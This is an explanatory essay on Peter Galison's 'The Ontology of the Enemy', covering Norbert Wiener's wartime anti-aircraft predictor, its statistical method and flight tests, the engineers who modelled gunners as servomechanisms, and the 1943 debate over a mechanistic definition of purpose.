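# Peter Galison's "The Ontology of the Enemy" and the military roots of cybernetics

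## The essay, its setting and its argument

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is that a hand reaching for a cup and an engine holding a ship on course both work by continually correcting their own errors. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1947, and over the following years it attracted engineers, physiologists, anthropologists and philosophers.

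*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) traces cybernetics to military research. The essay, by the historian of science Peter Galison, runs to some forty pages in the journal *Critical Inquiry* and follows Wiener's attempt during the Second World War to build a machine that would forecast where an enemy pilot was about to fly. Galison argues that Wiener came to think of the pilot as a self-correcting machine, then of the gunner trying to shoot the pilot down in the same way, and then of human beings in general. Galison calls Wiener's extension of the scheme to nature itself "a final move of totalization," in a passage that a reader copied onto the annotation site Hypothesis (2022).

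Galison's argument matters because most people meet cybernetics as a neutral technical language. A biologist can use terms like feedback, input and output for a cell as easily as a sociologist can for a city. If Galison is right, this vocabulary implies a view of people as opponents who can see only one another's moves.

Scholars still draw on the essay. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an introduction to one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering relies on it for his account of the field's wartime origin. Cao (2025) cites it in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* while tracing chatbots back to Wiener's wartime mathematics, but mistakenly says that Wiener was predicting the paths of missiles rather than aircraft.

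### Autumn 1940

Galison teaches at Harvard. His faculty page, *Prof. Peter L. Galison*, lists among his interests how groups of scientists with different training form shared languages where their fields meet. Cybernetics is a good example of such a language, and Wiener knew enough fields to help create it. He graduated from Tufts at fourteen and had a Harvard doctorate at eighteen. By the late 1930s he was a leading figure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had worked on quantum theory, ballistics and communication technology.

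On 20 September 1940 Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, asking for "some corner of activity in which I may be of use." The United States was not yet at war, but the German air force had opened its main assault on Britain on 13 August with almost 1,500 aircraft, and 448 civilians had died on 7 September alone. Galison recounts several of Wiener's early proposals. Wiener wanted to improve Bush's differential analyzer, a machine for solving differential equations, so that engineers could design wings and shells faster. He also suggested sending up containers of liquefied gas that would burst in the air and engulf a wide volume of sky.

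Wiener came to work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. In *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, Wiener (1961) explains that aircraft had become so fast that their speed was an appreciable fraction of the shell's. A gunner who aimed directly at the plane would miss, so he had to aim at where it would be when the shell arrived. Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview that shares the essay's title, put the shell's flight at up to 20 seconds, in which time a bomber flying at 400 kilometers an hour covers more than two kilometers.

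Wiener designed an anti-aircraft predictor that used the pilot's own recent flying to estimate the plane's next position. He thought the simplest guess, that the plane would fly straight on, had much to recommend it, since a pilot who weaves takes longer to reach the target and spends longer under fire. But he needed another method because the pilot would probably start to zigzag once the first shell had burst. Although the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, it impressed the officials who saw it.

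### The vocabulary

Negative feedback uses the difference between a system's actual and intended states to reduce that difference. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room's temperature drops below the setting and off when the room reaches it.

A servomechanism is a powered device that corrects its own output by negative feedback. Wiener's example is the steering engine of a ship. The helmsman turns the wheel, which opens steam valves, and the steam moves the tiller. As the tiller approaches the angle that matches the wheel, its motion shuts the valves. If friction holds the tiller back, the valves admit more steam on one side until the tiller reaches that angle, so the helmsman does not need to know how heavy the load is.

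A black box is a unit that engineers describe only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Most people treat a microwave oven this way, since they know what each button does and nothing about the circuit. According to Najafi and Galison, the term comes from wartime radar work. Wiener's own definition adds that the box operates on past as well as present input, which matters for prediction.

Wiener took the name cybernetics from the Greek word for steersman. In the passage reprinted in MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011), he says he also meant to honor ships' steering engines as one of the earliest well-developed feedback mechanisms. Cyberneticists use the same theory to describe a steering engine and a hand picking up a pencil, which is Wiener's everyday example. The hand moves so that its distance from the pencil, sensed through the eyes and muscles, shrinks at every stage. The person does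 not will each muscle to contract in turn.

Governors, thermostats and voltage regulators were not new in 1940. Pickering points out that steam-engine governors used negative feedback in the nineteenth century, and he argues that cybernetics began by generalizing the idea as far as it would go. Galison does not dispute the older history, but he claims that weapons could launch a cybernetic age in a way that these devices could not.

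Much of the generalizing took place at the Macy Conferences, ten meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. Umpleby (2008) writes in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* that the meetings were about circular causation and feedback in biological and social systems, and that only the last five have written proceedings.

### Three pictures of the enemy

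Ontology is the philosophical study of what kinds of things exist. Galison uses "ontology of the enemy" to mean the kind of being that people at war take their opponent to be, and he calls an opponent imagined in this way the Enemy Other. He writes that enemies "were not all alike" and describes three versions from the Allied side.

One view of the enemy was racial. American, British and Australian troops often thought of Japanese soldiers as lice, ants or vermin. Galison quotes the Australian general Thomas Blamey, who called the Japanese soldier "a little barbarian" and approved of troops who saw him as vermin. In this view, the enemy was less than human, and there was no need to work out what he was thinking.

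Airmen who dropped bombs from several miles up saw the enemy as anonymous rather than as vermin. On 21 June 1942 a British censor at the Air Ministry reported on a batch of airmen's letters. Almost all of them expressed satisfaction that the Germans were now getting the punishment they had given others, yet the censor noticed "an absence of vindictiveness or fanaticism" and attributed this to the airmen's remoteness from the people they attacked. Galison uses the general's words and the censor's report as illustrations, and neither can show how many soldiers or airmen saw the enemy in these ways.

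Wiener was interested in a calculating opponent, seen from the ground rather than from the air. The bomber pilot is skilled and active, good at tactics and maneuver, but "separated by a gulf of distance, speed, and metal." A gunner cannot see his face or question him and has only the aircraft's motion to go on. That motion reflects both the pilot and his machine. Najafi and Galison give the example of a plane that rocks from side to side every two seconds. The cause could be a design fault, clumsy flying, or a regular gust of wind, and for Wiener's purposes it made no difference which. Galison thinks this picture of the enemy is less well known than the other two and in many ways more enduring, though he does not suggest that it replaced them.

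Galison also separates Wiener's calculating enemy from two ideas of "the Other" that his readers in the humanities would have had in mind. Edward Said's *Orientalism* examined how Western writers portrayed the peoples of the East as an inferior opposite, but Galison finds no sense in which Wiener saw the German pilot as racially inferior. For the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, ethics begins when one person recognizes another's humanity as something that cannot be argued away. The gunner does not have to recognize the calculating enemy in this way. The closest match Galison finds is Wiener's description of the players in game theory as "perfectly intelligent, perfectly ruthless operators," who meet as opposing forces of fundamentally the same kind.

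Because of that likeness, a description of the enemy as a capable, self-correcting system fits one's own side just as well, whereas soldiers who think of the enemy as vermin will not apply that description to themselves. In the interview, Galison offers a parallel from city planning. Thousands of American analysts spent the war working out which parts of German industry to bomb. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the officials who surveyed the ruins began asking in their reports what the same bombs would do to an American city, and early Cold War planners learned to map their own cities as targets and to disperse them. He grants that suburbs grew for many other reasons.

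### The company cybernetics kept

Galison groups cybernetics with two other sciences that dealt with a calculating enemy, and he links each to a war problem. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to use forces efficiently, dealt with hunting German submarines in the Atlantic, and cybernetics dealt with anti-aircraft fire. Game theory came to prominence in 1944 with a book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and strategists used it to work out what two sides should do when each expects the other to act as rationally as possible and neither knows where the other will bluff. All three deal with what Galison calls an "active oppositional intelligence," a phrase that *Validating Computer Security Methods* (2017) also uses. Wiener later called this opponent the Manichean devil. Galison has since added computer security to these sciences in work for JASON, a group that advises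 the US government on science.

Galison's argument fits some of these fields better than others. Game theory had mathematical roots from before the war, as Galison says himself, so the war did more to spread its use than to start it. The difficulty with cybernetics is that Galison's calculating opponent has to be both a strategist and a mechanism, and Wiener modeled the mechanism. Wiener concedes that if pilots could dodge as freely as a good poker player bluffs, gunners would have little chance of hitting them. He thought the problem worth attacking because pilots cannot dodge that freely. Too sharp a turn knocks the pilot unconscious, the plane responds late to its controls, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. The enemy Wiener's predictor had some hope of catching was therefore much less cunning than the enemy of game theory.

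### The argument in four steps

1. The war gave Allied scientists a distinct picture of the enemy as rational but inaccessible, someone they could know only through his moves.
2. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow modeled the enemy pilot as a servomechanism. They treated man and aircraft as one unit and tried to forecast its motion from its past.
3. Wiener extended the model to the Allied gunner, then to the body and the mind, and at last to nature.
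4. Cybernetics still carries meanings from that origin, including for people who use it far from any battlefield.

Galison's argument depends mostly on the extension from the pilot to everything else. He calls the move from pilot to gunner "a short step," and there was an engineering reason for it. A gunner takes time to react and a gun takes time to turn, so the designer of the whole system needs figures for those delays as much as for the plane. When Wiener retells the story in *Cybernetics*, he mentions the gunner first and then adds that the target also has a human at the controls. The order of sentences in an introduction from 1948 proves little about the order of his thoughts in 1941, but it raises the possibility that the enemy was one human component among several and not the model for the rest. Aiming at a bomber does not require a general theory of human intention, so the extension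 beyond the gunner needs some other explanation.

### Where the ideas came from and what they carry

Galison makes two kinds of claim. The first is causal, that cybernetics came out of the work on the predictor and the picture of the enemy that went with it. Letters, reports and dates can support or weaken this claim, and Wiener himself partly supports it. He recalls that he and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had agreed, long before they chose a joint subject, that the best opportunities lay in the neglected areas between the sciences. He writes of the choice itself, "The deciding factor in this new step was the war." Galison keeps the causal claim modest. He thinks it would be a mistake to see cybernetics as logically inevitable, and as a historian he declines to say that events had to happen as they did.

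His other, much bolder claim is that the cultural meaning of cybernetics is "indissolubly tied" to its genealogy, the history of how its concepts arose. He writes that the associations with weapons, opposing tactics and people as black boxes "do not so simply melt away."

The causal claim could be true even if the claim about meaning is false. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used feedback to describe how societies work, and Galison remarks in Najafi and Galison that Bateson "is not trying to kill people with torpedoes." A reader can accept every date in the essay and still question how Bateson's feedback loops relate to a bomber.

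Even if Wiener had worked out most of his ideas about feedback before 1940, the war might still have determined what those ideas meant to other people, because thousands of engineers and scientists came out of it with practical experience of black boxes and self-correcting devices. The American radar program alone cost $2 billion. Galison argues that when Wiener published his general theory, these engineers and scientists understood exactly what he was talking about, because they had learned it by building weapons.

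## How the anti-aircraft predictor modeled the pilot

Galison holds that Wiener and Bigelow modeled the enemy pilot as a servomechanism. Whether they did depends on what their predictor calculated. Wiener's *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) described the method and its first results to the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), the US body that funded the work. ("Fire control" is the military term for aiming guns.) Wiener reported a second round of tests in a letter sent on 15 January 1943, and the project ended that month.

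### Accuracy against stability

No circuit can output exactly where a plane will be in 20 seconds, so Wiener looked for circuits that came close. He tested some on Bush's differential analyzer, using flight paths made of straight segments. A circuit that forecast well along one segment overshot enormously at the corner where the next began. Adding stages made the forecast more accurate but made the overshoot grow exponentially, and with only a few stages the forecast was very rough.

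To forecast a position, a predictor has to estimate how fast it is changing, and a small jerk in the position briefly looks like a very high speed. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering up to 1945, reports that Wiener came to think this problem was "in the order of things" and compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He stopped looking for a perfect circuit and asked how much accuracy to give up for how much stability.

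Wiener needed a number for how bad a forecast was. The army cared about hits, but hits come in whole numbers, and his mathematics required a quantity that changes smoothly. He chose the mean square error, which is the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the flight. The best predictor is the one with the smallest mean square error.

Wiener knew that squared error was a poor stand-in for hits. He counted any burst within 40 yards of the plane as a hit, and he objected that squared error gives big misses too much weight, since a shell that bursts 100 yards away is as wasted as one that bursts a mile away. The NDRC's fire control division thought this claim too strong and added a footnote with British figures, in which some damaging rounds burst more than 400 feet from the target. Wiener also objected that reducing an error from 20 yards to 15 improves the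 score even though the shell would have destroyed the plane anyway.

Suppose one predictor is always 50 yards off, while another is 20 yards off nine times in ten and 300 yards off the tenth time. The first never scores a hit, while the second hits nine times in ten. But the first is better by Wiener's criterion, mean square error, because it scores 2,500 and the second scores 9,360. Wiener used this criterion because he had found no manageable way to treat the real problem directly.

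### Forecasting from ten seconds of flight

Wiener's forecast relies on autocorrelation, a measure of how closely a series of values resembles itself after a given delay. For a delay of five seconds, one multiplies each value by the value five seconds later and averages the products over the record. If a plane swings from one side to the other and back every ten seconds, its sideways motion has a high autocorrelation at ten seconds and a strongly negative one at five.

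The values he used were the plane's movements from one second to the next. The simplest case shows how the method works. Suppose a predictor looks only at the latest one-second movement, *d*, and forecasts that the plane will cover *x* times *d* in the next 20 seconds. The value of *x* with the smallest mean square error is

*x* = (C1 + C2 + … + C20) / C0

where C0 is the average of *d* squared and Cn is the autocorrelation of the movements at a delay of *n* seconds. If the plane never changes speed or direction, all the Cs are equal and *x* is 20, which is plain straight-line prediction. If the movements resemble one another less and less as the delay grows, *x* is smaller and the forecast is more cautious.

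Wiener forecast the plane's position from its last ten movements, finding their ten weights from ten equations. Ten movements connect 11 positions, so the forecast is a weighted sum of the plane's last 11 positions at one-second intervals, with weights that add up to 1. He calculated the forecast separately for each of two horizontal coordinates.

Some of the motion in the record came from the people tracking the plane. Wiener knew that tracking errors tend to swing with a period of about ten seconds. He found a gap at about 13.5 seconds in the record's spectrum, which breaks its motion down by the period of the swings. He attributed slower swings mainly to the plane and faster ones mainly to the trackers.

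The method he had to beat was much simpler. The memory-point method, which Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories had proposed, extends a straight line from an earlier position of the plane through its present one. In December Wiener compared his method with a version that always took the earlier position from 10 seconds back. In those 10 seconds the plane has moved X(now) − X(10 seconds ago). If it keeps the same speed and direction, it will move twice as far in the next 20, so the forecast is

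X(now) + 2 × [X(now) − X(10 seconds ago)] = 3X(now) − 2X(10 seconds ago)

Wiener's formula gives the same result if all ten of his weights equal 2. Both methods therefore use the same ten seconds of flight, and the difference is that Wiener calculated the weights from past data.

Long leads are hard partly because the memory-point formula multiplies any error in the plane's present position by 3. If the trackers put the plane 14 yards from its true position, the forecast is 42 yards out, which is enough to miss. The plane can also change course after the gun has fired. At 100 yards a second it flies 2,000 yards in 20 seconds, so a turn of 2 degrees just after firing puts it about 70 yards to the side of the predicted line. A turn of little more than one degree would take it outside the 40-yard radius. Neither method can allow for a turn that has not yet begun, except by using statistics on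 how often planes turn.

### The lights on the wall

Before they had records of real flights, Wiener and Bigelow generated tracks in the laboratory. Bigelow built an apparatus in which clockwork moved a guide light across a wall while an operator tried to follow it with a second light. The operator's control set the speed of his light, not its position, and Bigelow designed it to feel misleading. Galison adds that the guide light moved fast and the stick responded late. The experimenters wanted to reproduce the conflict between what a pilot sees and what he feels through his body. Wiener explains that they made the task too hard to do accurately because this kept the operator's errors statistically steady.

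One pen recorder traced the operator's error as it happened, and a second traced the same signal after it had passed through a prediction circuit. Wiener and Bigelow had adjusted the circuit to the autocorrelation of earlier runs, and it forecast the signal to a significant degree. Galison reports that each operator's performance closely resembled his own earlier runs but had no particular correlation with anyone else's, so data from one operator gave poor forecasts of another's performance.

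On 1 July 1942 four NDRC officials came to see the predictor, including Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the fire control section, and George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who supervised the project. Stibitz worked the control himself and recalled, in a memoir that Mindell quotes, "It gave me the feeling of having my mind read." According to the record of the visit that Galison quotes, the instrument's behavior at a 1-second lead was "positively uncanny." Weaver threatened to bring a hacksaw next time and cut through the table legs to look for hidden wires. But the predictor could forecast at most 2 seconds ahead, and Weaver was not yet convinced that it was useful.

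According to the record of the same day, Wiener said the equipment was one of the closest mechanical approaches to physiological behavior anyone had made. The record also describes the predictor as based on good behavioristic ideas, because it forecast what an organism would do from its past behavior without studying its structure. By the summer of 1942, then, Wiener was already thinking about more than aircraft, and his evidence was a person following a light in a laboratory.

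### Flights 303 and 304

At the end of the summer, the fire control section told Wiener and Bigelow to learn more about how aircraft fly before anyone decided whether to put the theory into practice. They toured military and research sites without an itinerary or authorization. Weaver, whose office began receiving telegrams about them, wrote that the matter should go under "innocents abroad." They came back with records of flights 303 and 304 from the Army's Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina. Mindell places the experiment with the lights after this tour, but Wiener's report places it before, which makes the flights a first test on real aircraft.

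In December Wiener worked out his weights from flight 303 and then used them on flight 304. In January he started instead from Bode's original method, which keeps the memory point fixed at the start of the course, and corrected its sideways errors with statistics from both flights.

| Test | Statistical method | Memory point 10 seconds back | Fixed memory point |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942, flight 303 | 43 hits | 41 hits | – |
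| December 1942, flight 304 | 48 hits | 53 hits | – |
| January 1943, flight 303 | 23 hits | 22 hits | 6 hits |
| January 1943, flight 304 | 49 hits | 55 hits | 35 hits |

The memory-point score for flight 303 is almost twice as high in December as in January, and Wiener does not explain why, so it is safer to compare scores within a month than between months. In both months, the statistical method is ahead by one or two hits on flight 303 and behind by five or six on flight 304.

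The December results also show what was wrong with the mean square criterion. Wiener's method had the lower mean square error on both flights, and its forecast was closer 54 percent of the time across the two, but the straight-line method still scored 94 hits to his 91. Wiener noted that a least-squares method "is dominated by its bad points," and most of his advantage came at the beginning of flight 303, where the straight-line method made very large errors and his made smaller ones.

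Wiener could easily design a method that did somewhat better on either flight alone, but he found none that did better on both. A statistician today would call this overfitting, because the weights captured chance features of one flight record that did not recur in the other.

In December, Wiener suggested three possible causes for the predictor's poor performance. The tracking might have been bad, ten seconds of past flight might have been too little, or the plane might have had too much time to change its motion during the shell's 20 seconds in the air. He was convinced that the last mattered most. The January test partly supports him, because he dropped the ten-second limit and still did no better than straight-line prediction.

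Wiener concluded that the work on long-range predictors had reached "the point of diminishing returns" and recommended that the services concentrate on equipment that was quick to make and simple to use. He expected his method to do better when predicting well under 20 seconds ahead, but at those ranges it had to compete with light automatic guns, whose crews could watch their tracer shells and correct their aim. A proper design would need records of tens and probably hundreds of flights. He recommended a study of such records as part of the services' long-term program but thought that any large improvement was too distant to matter in the war.

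According to Mindell, Bigelow had reached the same conclusion by November and doubted that Wiener would admit it. The NDRC ended the project after spending just over $30,000 on Wiener and Bigelow's two contracts, less than a third of one percent of the fire control budget. Mindell finds it odd that the committee stopped such cheap and important work, and he does not think the surviving documents fully explain the decision.

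### A pilot or a flight path

In a passage that Galison quotes, Wiener and Bigelow attribute the irregularity of a plane's path to the pilot, who "behaves like a servo-mechanism" as he struggles with an aircraft that responds late. The further he is from doing what he intends, the harder he corrects. A model based on this theory of how people fly would need to represent the course the pilot wants, his departure from it, and the plane's delay.

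Wiener's calculation represents none of these. It takes a series of positions and finds the weights that would have forecast the series best. Mindell notes that the underlying theory also applied to economic data. Pickering describes the device simply as extrapolating from tracking data, which fits the calculation better than talk of a mechanical pilot does. Other engineers who extended the theory also worked with signals. *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction* (Zadeh and Ragazzini, 1950) treats the signal as a smooth curve plus random variation, and neither part stands for a person.

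The position data Wiener used combined the plane's own motion with the effects of wind gusts and the trackers' mistakes. The trackers at Camp Davis measured only angles and assumed a constant height, so any climb or dive appeared in the data as a horizontal movement that never happened.

The predictor's calculation did not depend on what caused the plane's motion, which fits Galison's claim that Wiener treated the pilot as a black box. It gives less support to the claim that Wiener modeled the pilot as a servomechanism, because a servomechanism has a specific internal process that compares a result with a goal. The servomechanism idea gave Wiener and Bigelow a reason to expect regular patterns in a pilot's flying, but the predictor would have worked just as well if the patterns had another cause.

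According to Scherffig (2009), in *The Human Being as a Servo*, the predictor itself uses feedback. It compares each forecast with the position it later observes and adjusts itself step by step to reduce its error. This description fits the design better than the December test, in which Wiener calculated the weights by hand and left them fixed.

Scherffig and Mindell both criticize Galison for staying too close to Wiener's own account and neglecting the engineers around him, who were already studying human operators as servomechanisms. Wiener's reports suggest some further objections, which are inferences and not taken from either critic.

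Wiener's test pilots on flights 303 and 304 flew roughly straight courses from an American base, and had no reason to dodge because nobody was shooting at them. In January Wiener wrote that a plane taking deliberate evasive action at 10,000 feet or more turned too much during the shell's flight for prediction to be worthwhile. He wanted to correct for the small deviations of a pilot who was trying to fly straight. Galison writes that Wiener blamed his failure on "the enemy's capacity to maneuver," but Wiener's own phrase covers changes of flight pattern "whether voluntary or involuntary."

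The mean square criterion was also poorly suited to a cunning opponent. Galison illustrates the problem with ten planes that fly the same path and then separate. The forecast with the smallest total squared error is the average of their ten later positions. If five planes turn left and five turn right, the predictor aims between them and may miss all ten.

Accounts differ on whether the predictor learned afresh from each pilot. In Najafi and Galison, the interviewer suggests that the model starts empty each time and fills up with one pilot's run, and Galison agrees that it was based on "that particular run, with that pilot, at that time." This is close to what happened with the lights, but for aircraft Wiener insisted that a method was justified only if it was "transferable to other courses." He had little choice. Mindell notes that the theory assumed a very long past record, whereas a gun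 crew could track a target for only a few seconds before it needed a forecast. Galison's essay is more careful than the interview and presents a predictor tuned to an individual pilot as a possible refinement.

Much of Galison's reading survives these objections. Wiener and Bigelow did think of the pilot in mechanical terms, and the remarks from July 1942 show that Wiener saw a general lesson about behavior in the machine before the flight tests failed. The idea could influence him even without a working weapon. But the objections undermine the version Galison gives in the interview, where an "enormously successful prediction of where the plane would be" comes first and Wiener then applies the method to his own gunner. The successful predictions were of people in a laboratory, a second or two ahead. Those people were supposed to stand in for pilots, but their task of keeping one light on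 another was also much like a gun crew's task of tracking a plane.

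## From the pilot to purpose, mind and nature

### The gunner

In a passage of his memoirs that Hypothesis reproduces from Galison's essay, Wiener gives a practical reason for treating the gunner like the pilot. He saw no prospect of removing the human element from the enemy's behavior, and a full mathematical treatment required putting every part of the system on "a single basis, either human or mechanical." Since he and Bigelow understood gun machinery better than psychology, they looked for a mechanical analogue of both the gunner and the pilot.

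It matters to this reasoning that the pilot was an enemy, because an army can replace its own gunners with machinery but not the pilot of the other side's bomber. By 1945 Ivan Getting, who designed radar-controlled gun systems at MIT, was urging the US Navy to replace its gunners. Mindell reports Getting's complaints that human operators guessed wrongly, reacted slowly and succumbed to "battle fever." If Wiener remembered his reasoning correctly, he had to include human behavior in the equations because of the pilot, and he then included the gunner's because the equations had to describe both men in the same way.

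Mindell and Scherffig tell the story without the pilot. Both give an important place to telephone amplifiers, which distorted speech in the 1920s because vacuum tubes do not amplify every signal in proportion. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories found a way around the tubes. He built an amplifier far stronger than he needed and fed part of its output back to oppose the input, which *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes as "throwing away" most of the amplification. If the tubes multiply a signal by A and the circuit returns a fraction B of the output, the whole unit multiplies the signal by

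A / (1 + A × B)

With A at 100,000 and B at one hundredth, the result is 99.9. If the tubes age and A falls by half, the result is still 99.8. An engineer can therefore describe the unit by what it does to a signal, without referring to the tubes. Scherffig sees the later idea of the black box in this separation of function from material.

Feedback can make errors worse. Every loop takes time, and a correction that comes back half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the error. If the correction is strong enough, the error grows and the amplifier howls. Black's colleague Harry Nyquist developed a stability criterion that lets an engineer determine from a loop's properties whether its errors will die away or build up.

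Harold Hazen came to feedback through his work on calculating machines at MIT. One machine, the product integraph, needed two people to follow curves by hand while a motor moved a pen to record the answer. The motor had to copy the motion of a delicate meter without drawing any power from it, so Hazen drove it by the difference between where the pen was and where it should have been. In 1934 he published a general definition of the servomechanism based on this principle, and Black published his account of the feedback amplifier the same year. Wiener was close to this work, since he had proposed a calculating machine of his own and Hazen built a fast servomechanism for it.

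Scherffig points out that the people following curves on the integraph were already doing a gunner's job. Hazen made the same connection after visiting the army's anti-aircraft research sites. On 13 May 1941 he wrote to Weaver that engineers should learn all they could about the dynamics of "the human being as a servo." He admitted that this made the operator "nothing more or less than a robot" but added that this was what the operator was, or should be.

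The psychologist Samuel Fernberger expanded on Hazen's suggestions and led a research program that the NDRC set up. Psychologists and engineers measured how friction, gear ratios, loud noises, electric shocks and drugs affected people at the controls. They also brought over five British seamen who had operated fire control equipment, two of whom had broken down in combat off Crete. The researchers could not identify those two through psychiatric interviews, inkblot tests, eye examinations or electric shocks.

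Enoch Ferrell of Bell Laboratories took the comparison with amplifiers furthest. In a memorandum of 20 May 1942 he traced the loop in a tracking crew. The eye and brain detect the gap between the crosshairs and the target, the muscles amplify that signal, and the handwheel turns the telescope to close the gap. Ferrell applied Nyquist's criterion to this loop and explained jerky tracking as a correction that comes back out of step. In Britain the engineer Arnold Tustin found that he could approximate an operator's response with a short formula:

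response = a × error + b × (rate of change of the error), after a delay

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly the operator reacts to the size of the error and to its growth. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, working on the same problem, concluded that the operator behaves like an "intermittent correction servo," which corrects in separate steps rather than continuously.

Hazen's letter came more than five months after the NDRC first contracted for Wiener's prediction work, but about a year before the spring of 1942, when Mindell finds Wiener first mentioning the operator as a feedback element. So Hazen did not need Wiener's influence to see a gunner as a servomechanism. It is harder to show that Wiener depended on Hazen for the idea. Mindell and Scherffig both point out that Wiener visited laboratories studying human operators, but he did so in late 1942, months after he had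 begun to describe operators in this way. His earlier contact with Hazen is a more likely source, as is Bigelow, who had worked for the gyroscope company Sperry. Neither history includes a letter or report that settles the question.

The engineers' work undercuts one part of Galison's explanation. In Najafi and Galison, he says that the input-output approach was "suggested by the fact that you have no access to the pilot." Hazen and Ferrell took the same approach to men they could have questioned, because they already described amplifiers and motors that way. They were working on air defense, so the war still mattered a good deal, but their approach did not depend on an enemy whose mind was inaccessible. Scherffig notes that even the term "black box" entered *Cybernetics* only with the second edition.

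Mindell reports that Wiener never cited Black, Nyquist, Bode or Hazen in his writing on cybernetics, though he did honor James Clerk Maxwell's 1867 paper on governors. Wiener also benefited from secrecy, because he could publish what he liked once his contract ended, while the engineers who stayed on war work could not do so until at least 1945.

### Purpose

Wiener's first publication on the subject came out in January 1943, the month his predictor project ended. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set out to describe people, animals and machines in the same terms. (Teleology is explanation by purpose.) They define an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies it. A behavioristic study, in their sense, looks only at how output relates to input and leaves out what the object is made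 of. They then divide behavior step by step:

| Behavior | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The energy comes from outside the object | A thrown stone |
| Active but random | The object supplies the energy but has no goal | Firing a gun at random |
| Purposeful, without feedback | No signal from the goal alters the act once it starts | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback | Signals from the goal correct the act as it proceeds | An amoeba following a source |
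| Purposeful, with feedback and prediction | The object heads for where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse |

They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior that uses feedback. They also rank predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they have to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggest that human beings may differ from other mammals partly because humans can make predictions of a much higher order.

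A gunner aiming at a bomber also has to foresee two paths, so the paper contains the anti-aircraft problem in civilian terms. Mindell thinks secrecy partly explains why the examples are biological. The parallel with gunnery supports Galison's claim that the general theory came out of the predictor. It also raises a difficulty for him, because the model of purpose in these examples is the hunter. The cat has a goal and corrects its course, while in the theory the mouse needs only a path that the cat can extrapolate. The cat corresponds to the gun and its crew, and the mouse to the pilot. Galison's essay names both the predictor and the "servomechanical enemy" as the prototype for human beings, but the 1943 paper fits the predictor much better.

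Rosenblueth gave the theory a second source, unrelated to aircraft. He had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, whose 1932 book *The Wisdom of the Body* described how the body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. He also knew patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when asked to bring a glass of water to his mouth, he swings it back and forth in wider and wider movements until the water spills. A machine that chases a moving light does the same if it overshoots and then corrects too hard. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the likeness so vivid that they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback. Pickering credits Rosenblueth's thinking for the way the paper groups machines with animals and people.

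They also used physiology to defend purpose as a scientific idea. A person who decides to drink chooses the goal, not the muscles, which then act without further instruction. They therefore called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact." Their general definition was looser. Behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event. They conceded that this definition was vague, even "operationally largely meaningless," but thought the concept of purpose too useful to give up.

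A young philosopher at Brown University attacked the definition seven years later. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that even a motionless object exhibits "behavior" on their account if the things around it move. Galison recounts his main counterexamples:

- A clock runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve.
- A brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by.
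- Someone fixes a lead weight to the rim of a roulette wheel.
- A missile travels to its target along a taut wire.

The 1943 paper had already excluded ordinary clocks, because their movement has no particular end state, and ordinary roulette wheels, because their makers design them to be purposeless. Taylor's versions each reach a final condition that an observer could call a goal. He thought that "target-seeking missile" was only a metaphor, and that redefining purpose was like swapping the plus sign with the multiplication sign: "entirely correct, but scarcely significant."

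Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object." They accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful but insisted that it was passive, whereas guided missiles and predictors are active.

That answer works for the wheel, which someone has to spin, and the brick, which gravity pulls down, but not for the clock. Under the 1943 definition, an object is active if it supplies the energy for its own output, including stored energy, as a wound clock does with its spring. A missile on a wire is also active because it has its own engine.

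Perry had published a better test in 1917, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. It distinguished a thing that merely ends up in some state from one that acts to keep itself there. A clock that runs down just stops, but a self-winding clock restores the tension its spring has lost. The evidence for such a mechanism, Perry wrote, is that its action regularly offsets "varying disturbances." Taylor's clock and the brick fail this test. If someone repairs a fault in the clock on the afternoon of New Year's Eve, the clock will not adjust so as to break down by midnight anyway, and if the passer-by steps aside, the brick will not swerve.

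The missile on the wire is a harder case because a taut wire pulls the missile back on course and follows a moving target. Rosenblueth and Wiener could say that the wire, not the missile, supplies the correcting force. They would then have to ask whether the correction is active rather than whether the object is, which would improve their definition.

Perry also applied his idea to coughing, which clears the throat, and to hunger, which sends an animal to look for food. So a philosopher had described self-correction as a mark of living things a generation before anyone tried to predict a bomber's path. Unlike Wiener, Perry had no mathematics of feedback and no machines like Hazen's to compare with the body.

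Taylor's deeper complaint was about inner states. Galison reports that Taylor thought intention and desire were as real as more tangible acts, and saw no reason to abandon a concept just because science could not use it. Sorting machines into active and passive does not answer this complaint. A prisoner who longs to leave a locked cell may sit still, so he has a purpose without correcting anything. Self-correction is good evidence that something is pursuing a goal, but it is not the same as wanting the goal.

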